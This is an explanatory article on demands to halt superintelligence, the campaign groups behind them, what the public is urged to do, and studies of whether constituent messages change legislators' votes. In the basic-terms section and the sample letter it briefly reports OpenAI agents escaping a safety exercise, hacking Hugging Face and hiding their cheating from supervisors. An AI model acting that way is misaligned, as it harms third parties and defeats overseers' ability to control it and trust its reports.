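# What the public is asked to do about AI risk, and the case for halting superintelligence until alignment is solved

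## What are advocates asking for?

Since 2023, a loose alliance of researchers, campaign groups and politicians has urged governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet, but several of the largest AI companies say they intend to. Campaigners fear that its makers would be unable to control it and that this could lead to human extinction. When people ask what they can do, campaigners usually tell them to contact their legislators, talk to others about the risk, and support a halt to superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely.

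People who call for a "halt" want different things. Some want it to last six months, and others want it to be permanent. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies also began to call for a slowdown, which is easy to mistake for a halt but would not stop development.

### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult because engineers train a model on very large amounts of data, reward the outputs they like, and then test the result, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A model can do well in training and still act against its developers' wishes in a situation they did not foresee. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a safety exercise and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.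 According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. They included OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and its Astra by September 2026. By then, any demand defined relative to GPT-4 was long out of date.

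Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that current systems already write software, analyse experiments and help develop future models, while people remain in charge. If a system could design a better successor with hardly any human help, and the successor could do the same, the gains would compound. The step from a frontier model to superintelligence might then be short, leaving little time to test the new systems.

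Superintelligence has no agreed definition, so proposals to ban it could cover different systems. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower threshold of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Both definitions concern ability alone. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, adds loss of control to his definition in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which describes swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". Read strictly, Miotti's wording would exclude a vastly superhuman system that people could control from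 the ban, whereas the Institute's wording would prohibit it until the conditions for lifting the prohibition were met.

### Pause, prohibition and pacing

Four demands circulate, and they differ in what has to stop and in what would let it start again.

A time-limited pause suspends the training or release of more capable systems for a set period. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

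A conditional prohibition is a legal ban on building superintelligence that legislators can lift only once a stated condition is met. In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition that would last until there was both scientific consensus on safety and public support.

A permanent prohibition has no exit condition. US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for one on 3 September 2026, as Axios reported.

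Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for it in September 2026, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations*).

Some advocates have asked only for the means to slow down. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this explained much of the letter's reach, because people could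 sign it without believing it was time to act. The letter had 1,171 signatures in late July and, according to Willison, 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI replied that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. By September Amodei was asking for a slowdown.

Advocates can make more than one of these demands, since they apply to different things. Sanders called for both a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona did the same in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Other advocates see the demands as competing. Miotti objects that pacing would still lead to superintelligence, only more slowly.

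Even allies describe the proposal differently. In the press release for the October 2025 statement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same document Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it". Russell's description is more soothing and captures the intention, but a rule that forbids something until certain conditions are met still forbids it today. For the companies concerned, the rule differs in practice from a ban only if someone can eventually meet those conditions.

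### From six months to an open-ended ban

Public demands of this kind began in earnest with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Institute asked every AI laboratory to begin an immediate pause, lasting six months or more, in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

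Staff at the Future of Life Institute drafted the letter in consultation with Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the text leaked before its release and that pranksters added false names. It also had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a workable proxy. Policy people now call a trigger based on training computation a compute threshold.

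The signatories did not ask for an end to AI research in general, the withdrawal of products already on sale, or a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither "superintelligence" nor "extinction" appears in the main text. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". In one sentence they anticipated the later demand, saying that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, but they proposed no legal mechanism for this.

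No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter did not go nearly far enough and argued for an indefinite stop.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, sought broader support with a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023, that the world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it at release. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and this time also the company heads Altman, Amodei and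 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists AI professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked for attention to AI risk. It proposed no pause, law, treaty or deadline, so an executive could sign it and go on training larger models. Executives probably would not have signed it otherwise. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and by that standard it succeeded. However, it is weak evidence that any particular signatory supports a halt, and campaigners who cite it as evidence of such support overstate what it shows.

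The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. It is unclear how anyone would establish either condition. The names that the Institute publicised do not include the heads of the leading companies, who were prominent signatories in May 2023. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed again, joined by a wider political and religious mix that includes Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; evangelical leaders; a papal adviser on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan.

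The exact number of signatures is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 by the end of that October. The statement's own site has shown an undated figure of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website shows 134,015. This is probably the most recent count, because the list also includes a declaration from March 2026 and so dates from that month or later.

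Here too the signatories left out details, setting no date and naming no enforcing body. They did not ask companies to stop training their next models. Zvi argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that any reasonable implementation would leave AI development largely untouched for the next few years. The Institute presented the statement as a call for controllable tools rather than for slower AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that nobody had specified how a moratorium would work or how hard it would be to bring about, and that the writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the specifics. Both points seem fair. Legislators who want to act on such a short statement of principle have to supply nearly all the details themselves.

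Between 2023 and 2025, the Institute's demand became stricter but covered fewer systems. In 2023 it asked companies to pause work on every system more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to step in if they did not. In 2025 it called for an indefinite prohibition, but only on superintelligence, which did not exist. The narrower demand was easier to sign because it took nothing away from users of existing AI. It was also harder to apply, because a regulator can measure computation before a training run begins but cannot easily tell in advance whether the run will produce a superintelligence. The rise of automated AI research in 2026 has made this problem more pressing, and some campaigners have responded by targeting the research process itself.

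### The campaign groups

Five organisations account for most of what the public hears on the subject. Their current demands are not the same.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, with no fixed end date.
- ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti founded, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence at home and worldwide while other AI development continues. It has shared a draft bill with US congressional offices and backs one that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026.
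- PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023, wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. The pause would end on a condition rather than a date: developers must know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.
- The Future of Life Institute stands by its conditional prohibition and has added a nearer target. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on 28 September for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. Four days earlier Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, had welcomed calls for pacing but insisted on practical solutions.
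- The Center for AI Safety combines research, training for the field and advocacy. Its best-known demand is still the sentence of May 2023, that governments and others treat extinction risk as a global priority, and that sentence commits it to no particular kind of halt.

Smaller groups go further. Stop AI, which practises non-violent civil resistance, wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as any AI smarter than humans. This is a lower threshold than superintelligence as most of the other groups define it, so such a law would restrict AI development sooner. Despite their differences, the larger organisations have campaigned together. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls in general terms for keeping humans in charge of AI, as did trade unions and religious bodies.

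## What are members of the public told to do?

Campaign groups give the public much the same list of actions, from sending an email to changing careers. They disagree more about what people should ask for.

Most of this advice shares a theory of how a private citizen can affect AI development. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours for people who cannot change jobs, explains it most fully. It argues that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already want more careful AI development, but few of those people treat the issue as very important, so politicians can ignore it. If voters cared more and politicians knew it, the article argues, governments could act, because AI companies depend on a few thousand specialists and on machines from a handful of factories. On this theory, a useful action either makes other people care more or shows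 politicians how much people already care.

### Emails, calls and signatures

Nearly every group asks its supporters to contact a legislator. The first of MIRI's two main requests of new supporters is to ask their representatives to push for an international pause on frontier AI development. PauseAI's *Take action* calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered", which is gaming slang for something far stronger than it should be for the effort it takes. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* asks supporters to contact politicians because most do not know that AI could cause human extinction, and each message informs them.

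Several groups have built web tools that make contacting legislators quick. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* asks Americans for a few personal details, finds their House member and senators, and drafts a message. The user can edit the draft before the Institute sends it. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* works similarly, but the user first picks the issues to highlight. ControlAI lets people choose between an email, a letter and a phone call, and estimates that each takes one to three minutes. It will also print and mail the letter for people who use its *Mail your Congress Members* tool.

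80,000 Hours tells people to write the message themselves, because form letters and identical emails count for much less, and a message that an AI wrote and sent doesn't show that the sender cares. It expects calls and visits to stand out more as AI-written messages fill politicians' inboxes. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a form letter from the environmental group Food & Water Watch that asks Congress to pass the bill of that name, misspells "Anthropic" twice. An office that receives the same misspelling from a hundred people will know that each of them spent little time on the message. People who want to save time could use a tool to find the right offices and then replace its draft with their own words.

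Signing a statement takes even less effort. The Future of Life Institute still collects names for its Statement on Superintelligence, and PauseAI links to several petitions, including one for an international AI treaty. MIRI's newest request is *Do not accept*, a campaign it launched in November 2026. The website imitates the terms and conditions people click through when installing software, with lines such as "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control". Visitors who object add their name, email address and town.

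Organisers try to collect many signatures because each one reveals little about the voter who signed. Ekō wants a million for *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), which it plans to deliver to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives. Signatories call on governments to protect human dignity, creativity and work and to hold powerful AI companies accountable. The declaration contains no call for a halt and no mention of superintelligence, so anyone who wants a ban would need to sign something else.

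### A sample message

80,000 Hours gives the most detailed advice on what to write. The sender should say that they are a constituent and give their address, then explain what they sincerely think, why, and how it affects them. They should finish with one specific request and ask for a reply. Anyone whose real worry is extinction or a permanent loss of control should say so directly, or the office may file the message with more general complaints about AI. An invented chemistry teacher in Ohio might write this:

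| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Constituent | I live at 14 Elm Street, Dayton, and I teach chemistry at a high school in your district. |
| Concern | I am afraid that AI companies will build machines far more capable than any human before anyone knows how to control them. I think this could end in human extinction, and I no longer know what to tell my students about their future. |
| Evidence | In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Nobody had told them to. |
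| One specific request | Will you say publicly that you support an international ban on superintelligence until scientists agree on how to build it safely? Please write back with your answer. |

The teacher offers only one piece of evidence, and it is easy to check, so the number of agents should match what a staff member would find by looking it up. 80,000 Hours suggests telling legislators that more than a thousand agents escaped and hacked into the other company, but according to the summary in *Do not accept*, about 1,200 agents took part in the test and only around 700 joined the attack.

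A legislator can answer the request with yes or no. Someone who wants less than a ban could keep the other three parts and change the request. 5 Calls, a website that helps Americans phone Congress, has a script called *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* that asks representatives to cosponsor H.R. 9917. The bipartisan bill would require AI companies to keep the means to slow down or shut off their models. Making both requests in one message would let the office answer only the easier one. 80,000 Hours also recommends writing again every six months or so to mention what has changed.

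### Talking to other people

MIRI's *Take Action*, parts of which date from 2024, mainly asked most readers to start conversations about the risk. MIRI has since put contacting representatives first, but 80,000 Hours still begins its list with talking to friends, family and colleagues, and complains that many people skip this step. It reasons that people judge which views are sensible partly by listening to those they trust. It suggests that readers notice who is starting to worry and send them something to watch, explain their views in a group chat where the others already find them credible, or describe how their own thinking has changed.

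MIRI would rather people spend their time reaching larger audiences, and says a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be a better use of time than a private conversation. That is good advice for the few people who can get onto a podcast, but for most the choice is between talking to people they know and talking to nobody. PauseAI suggests some options between private conversations and podcasts, such as handing out flyers, making videos and memes, and persuading journalists and influencers to cover AI risk.

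80,000 Hours also wants people to post their views on social media repeatedly, even if this feels tedious. It claims that somebody is paying for networks of automated accounts that make support for the AI race look more common than it is. It admits that it does not know who is responsible, and its main evidence is weak, since it is only that the article's author sees such posts every day. The advice would still make sense if the author were wrong about the bots, because journalists and officials spend a lot of time on these sites and can only see the opinions that people post.

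### Chapters and meetings

People who want to do more can join a local group. ControlAI runs Citizens Chapters, which it describes as social, welcoming spaces for people who share the concern. PauseAI has local communities and encourages people to start one where none exists. Much of its organising happens on Discord, a chat platform, where volunteers work together on campaigns, videos and apps. For people who have no time for meetings, ControlAI also runs MicroCommit, which gives them tasks that take about five minutes a week.

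PauseAI says that the most important thing a persuasive person can do is to convince one person in government to work towards a global pause. Its *US Lobbying Guide* is meant to prepare people with no background in lobbying or advocacy to set up a meeting with their congressional office. PauseAI argues that members of Congress use such meetings to decide which bills to prioritise. 80,000 Hours also recommends visits, including to town halls and, in Britain, to the surgeries where MPs meet constituents.

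ControlAI's *How to Help* asks organisations to identify the officials who matter most for AI policy, meet them, make the case and offer them a written policy brief. It tells individual citizens that the main thing they can do is use ControlAI's automated form. PauseAI trusts amateurs with more of this work. A nervous volunteer could present the case badly, but a staff member will probably remember meeting a worried constituent better than an email.

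ControlAI has done a lot of this lobbying itself. In *Superintelligent AI*, the group reports briefing more than 400 lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and lists over 125 UK lawmakers as supporters of its campaign. It partly credits the thousands of messages those lawmakers received from the public. It also says it has helped Americans send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. These are the group's own counts, and they measure activity rather than changes in the law.

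### Protests and the march pledge

PauseAI asks supporters to join protests or organise their own. At the end of February 2026 it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. On 21 November PauseAI's British branch marched again, from near the BBC's central London office to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported hundreds of marchers, with placards such as "Just don't build AGI".

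In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining a protest march in San Francisco on 11 July, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. The organisers, Stop the AI Race, want the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if all the other major companies credibly do the same. Sloan admired the precision of this demand and would not have joined a march against AI in general. An executive who makes the promise would have to pause only if the competitors did too, which makes it awkward to refuse.

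MIRI's second request to new supporters, also conditional, is to pledge to march in Washington, DC, for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it, according to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The organisers would then set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. If pledges never reach 100,000, the organisers will put their efforts into other strategies. Their reason for the threshold is that a large march can be very powerful but a small one "can send the wrong message".

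The latest available count, from 31 May 2026, is 1,056 pledges, or about one per cent of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked for updates without promising to attend. The pledge has no deadline, and the organisers say reaching the target might take months or years.

A conditional pledge works like a crowdfunding campaign in which backers pay only if the project reaches its goal. People who would feel foolish in a crowd of 50 can sign up knowing they won't end up in one. But 99,999 pledges would produce no march, and in the meantime legislators see only a number on a website. Supporters also promise to travel on a date that nobody has chosen yet, so some will surely not come.

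PauseAI, by contrast, treats small protests as the way to build large ones. Joseph Miller, who directs its British branch, told Transformer in February that the tiny protest eight months earlier "was leading to this". The London crowds grew several times over between those two events, which supports him, but the reports of "hundreds" in November do not show whether they have grown since. Crowds of that size are still far smaller than the kind of march MIRI has in mind.

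Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026 in support of a freeze on AI. The campaign's partners include the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United.

PauseAI rejects violence of any kind. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI publicly and unequivocally condemned the attack.

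### Money and careers

People with more money than time can donate. PauseAI takes donations and sells merchandise, and MIRI asks for funders. MIRI's *Take Action* also lists other organisations to support, including the Center for AI Safety and the research group Epoch AI, though MIRI says it does not fully agree with all of them.

Changing career is the most demanding step. 80,000 Hours says that switching to work on AI risk full time is "fantastic" for those who can, and presents everything else as advice for the majority who cannot. MIRI puts policy and advocacy first among the careers it considers promising, especially work that brings the US and other countries closer to having an "off-switch" for dangerous AI projects. It also recommends computer security, which could buy time by preventing the theft of powerful models.

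The groups differ on whether newcomers should go into alignment research. PauseAI tells newcomers to consider switching to advocacy unless they are extremely skilled or have had significant new insights, because it thinks that without a pause they won't have time to become useful. It asks established researchers to speak publicly more often and to sign calls for a pause. MIRI thinks alignment research is very unlikely to succeed with superintelligence, and warns that some of it also makes AI more capable. But it still considers the research worth pursuing alongside other efforts, and strongly supports some of it, such as efforts to understand what happens inside a model.

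PauseAI's advice depends on superintelligence being close. Somebody who needs three years of training will arrive too late if it is three years away, but could do a decade of useful work if it is fifteen years away. PauseAI's proposed pause would also end only when developers know how to build such systems safely, and the advice does not address the need for people to work that out. If most newcomers became campaigners instead, a pause might come sooner but last longer.

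PauseAI has separate advice for people who work in AI. It tells them not to work towards superintelligence, and not to build, share or even discuss an idea that would make AI systems ten times faster. It also asks them to talk to colleagues and managers about the risks, press their employer to take an official position, and hold a seminar on AI safety at work. It does not say whether employees of a company trying to build superintelligence should resign or change teams.

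Some AI company employees have resigned. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people developing superintelligence think it may kill everyone before the end of the decade. Miotti credited him with alerting lawmakers around the world. Employees who stay can also speak out, as more than a thousand did in July when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*. PauseAI suggests a more modest step, signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

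### Advice on manner

MIRI asks its supporters to be candid and open, to ask other people what they believe, and to care more about the truth than about winning each argument. It warns that manipulation is much more likely to backfire than to help, however high the stakes. It also advises against acting merely because "something must be done".

PauseAI puts more weight on speaking forcefully. In *Take action*, it tells people to be bold and to leave out hedging and caveats by default, mentioning them only in footnotes or when somebody asks. It worries that frightened people make themselves sound calm. Yet its *Communication strategy* tells supporters to "emphasize uncertainty" and not to say that AI will take over or that human-level AI will arrive within a given number of years.

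A speaker can follow both pieces of advice by being blunt about how worried they are and careful about what they predict. They can say "I am frightened, and I think governments should stop this" without a caveat, but "AI will kill everyone by 2030" needs one. A speaker who gives that caveat only when asked will leave most listeners with a false idea of how sure anyone can be. On this point PauseAI's default conflicts with MIRI's request for candour.

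People can be candid about the risk while saying different things. The organisers of MIRI's march write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they say this is not hyperbole. They are being candid because they believe it. A supporter who puts the risk at ten per cent would mislead people by repeating that claim, and can make a strong case for a halt without it.

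PauseAI also asks people to use simple language and show their emotions. MIRI's recent campaign relies heavily on emotion. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rcc (2026) argued that the campaign's film would not convince people new to the subject, because it shows why extinction would be terrible, which nobody disputes, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Another commenter replied that plenty of people already know the idea and distrust AI companies. Either could be right about the film, but a person writing to a legislator has room to give that explanation and should do so.

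MIRI's other main piece of advice is to build a broad, bipartisan coalition, because it fears AI risk will become a partisan issue. The Future of Life Institute has worked hard at this. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists the American Federation of Teachers among the backers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, along with Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The October walkout looks less bipartisan, since most of Irreplaceable's partners come from the American left, including one called Schools Drop ICE, after the US immigration enforcement agency. Such groups can bring in far more people than AI campaigners have managed alone, but they could also lead Republicans to see AI risk as their opponents' cause.

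Broad coalitions can be uncomfortable for their members. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, one participant in the February march expected superintelligence to kill everyone and wanted the companies to stop, but was otherwise optimistic about AI and thought some of the other marchers' complaints, such as the one about water use, were "dumb". Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and future dangers. That is true of a march, but the partners will have to agree on what specifically to prohibit by the time there is a bill.

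### Disagreements about what to ask for

Data centres are the clearest example. ControlAI says it does not support moratoria on AI data centres because they fail to deal with the extinction risk from superintelligence. Food & Water Watch also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but its form letter accuses AI companies of "ruining communities and our environment with dirty AI data centers" as well. A local moratorium might please people who live near a proposed site, but it would do little to prevent superintelligence if the company built in the next state or abroad instead, so ControlAI has the better argument on extinction risk alone.

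The groups also disagree about whether to ask for a slowdown. 80,000 Hours suggests asking legislators to slow down AI's ability to improve itself, or to support "pacing the frontier", and notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have backed the idea. Miotti rejects pacing, but his group, ControlAI, supplied the content for the 5 Calls script on the AI Kill Switch Act, which also falls short of a ban. Rejecting pacing is compatible with supporting the act if the act is a first step, because a government that wants to halt AI development will need companies to be able to stop.

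MIRI tells new supporters to ask their representatives for an international pause on frontier AI development and to pledge to march for a treaty banning superintelligence. The pause would affect AI companies' next models, but the treaty might not. Users of the Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* ask for less than either. They call for "responsible AI development and regulation", which a legislator could support while opposing any kind of halt.

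Groups also disagree about whether to ask one country to act alone. The organisers of MIRI's march say a ban in a single country is not useful, because developers elsewhere would carry on until one of them succeeded. ControlAI wants national bans as well as an international agreement. 80,000 Hours is more hopeful about the US acting alone. It thinks a US government that made the issue a top priority could easily stop its own companies, then use persuasion, concessions, threats or, as a last resort, sabotage to keep China from racing ahead. It tells people outside both countries that their governments matter too, since even a middle-sized power could prompt others to act by declaring recursive self-improvement a national emergency.

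## Do calls, letters and marches change what legislators do?

In two experiments, calls and emails from constituents changed how US state legislators voted on little-known bills. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would be a national law that a rich industry has strong reasons to oppose. Campaigners for a ban can so far point to signatures, debates and draft bills, but not to changes in the law.

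### Messages from constituents

A campaign usually contacts the legislators who seem easiest to win over, so it can't find out whether its messages work by comparing those legislators with the ones it left alone. A field experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which legislators to contact.

Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, ran an experiment in New Hampshire with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He divided 120 state legislators at random and directed the coalition's email campaign at only one group, according to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review of research for campaigners. In *Ask the expert* (2023), Bergan estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. Each targeted legislator received about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on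 the Effective Altruism Forum.

In 2011 Bergan tested phone calls, this time with all 148 members of the Michigan legislature and a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Callers phoned constituents, told them about the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office on the spot (Bergan and Cole 2015, *Call Your Legislator*). The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator over two weeks, and none to a control group. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

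Legislators who got 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who got 22. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suspects that state legislators hear from so few people about most bills that a handful of calls is enough to influence them. The experiment was too small to confirm this or rule it out. Neither trial can give a precise estimate of the effect, because in a group of 60 legislators three votes change the result by five percentage points.

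Messages might work because legislators often don't know what their voters want. Butler and Nickerson tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. A later reanalysis put the effect at nearly twice the original estimate, on the theory that legislators had also influenced like-minded colleagues. Coppock withdrew that claim in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding an error in his code, but the original result still stands.

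Information about voters' opinions can also hurt a campaign, because a legislator who learns that voters dislike a proposal has a reason to oppose it. Such information will help campaigners for a halt only where the public agrees with them.

Later experiments have been less encouraging about expert arguments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. One lobbyist, a disabled veteran, met legislators in their offices to brief them on bills that would help veterans. The legislators assigned to him co-sponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he covered, against 16.3 per cent in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefing to other legislators and increased support by about four points, after adjusting for which bills he covered. In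 the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Almost none of them tweeted, and these experiments found no effect either.

These lobbyists were offering policy details, whereas the callers in Michigan were showing what voters wanted. Camp and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan, which found that a call from an interest group's employee had no effect, but also found some evidence that calls from constituents were persuasive. This supports 80,000 Hours' advice to mention being a constituent, since constituents have a vote even if they may know less about AI than a lobbyist does.

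### Form letters and personal ones

Congressional staff say that personal messages influence lawmakers more than form letters do. In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, which *Writing Your Representatives* summarises, senior staff ranked visits from constituents highest, then individual messages, then lobbyists, then form messages. Most still said form messages had some influence. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a finding that 88 per cent of staff say personalised emails influence the lawmaker they work for, though only 19 per cent of those say the emails have a lot of influence. Staff have a reason to tell a pollster that their boss listens to voters, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

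Sending more messages may not help. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a study based on a survey of state legislators, found that the number of messages made no difference on prominent issues and had a negative effect on obscure ones. The proposed explanation is that an extra email now takes almost no effort to produce, so legislators can't tell from a full inbox whether anybody cares, and they go by whether they trust the source. This counts against one-click tools, although the New Hampshire emails seem to have worked and were probably mostly form letters too.

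Legislators also discount people who disagree with them. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials to judge an imaginary constituent who had emailed about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email thought its writer understood the issue less well, was less sincere and was less typical of the community. When the writer summarised and cited a study, officials rated the writer's understanding more highly, and the citation did not lower their other ratings. Claiming to have "read a lot" helped less. The experiment measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their votes, but it supports putting one solid piece of evidence in a letter, especially to a legislator who is likely to be sceptical.

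### Who gets a meeting

Constituents have an advantage in getting meetings, but donors may have a larger one. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff filled in a mock diary for their representative. 50CAN reports that the staff favoured constituents and gave no significant preference to people connected with a political action committee, which raises money for campaigns.

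Real offices behaved differently in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns, but told only a randomly chosen set of offices that they were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often. The offices did not already know these ordinary donors, and the researchers point out that big donors presumably get access more easily still. A volunteer who follows PauseAI's lobbying guide should expect to meet a junior member of staff.

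### From a state bill to a national ban

The Michigan and New Hampshire bills were among the easiest kinds to campaign on. The anti-bullying bill, which required schools to write a policy on bullying, got little media attention, the parties had not settled into opposing positions, and nobody stood to lose billions of dollars if it passed. Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues.

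Congress is also much harder to reach. A New Hampshire legislator has about 3,000 constituents, so three emails are one per thousand constituents. Matching that rate in a US House district would take about 760 emails. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that each member of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. ControlAI's US supporters had sent 195,000 messages by June 2026. If all of them had gone evenly to the 535 members of Congress, each office would have received about 365 in total, or perhaps a third of one week's contacts.

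The essay also roughly models how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. Its estimates are about 17,000 in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. On the central estimate, 195,000 messages about the same vote would have about a one in eleven chance of changing the result. The model scales up the two small state experiments by population and adds a factor of two because Congress gets more attention, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, a one in eleven chance would be well worth the couple of minutes each message takes.

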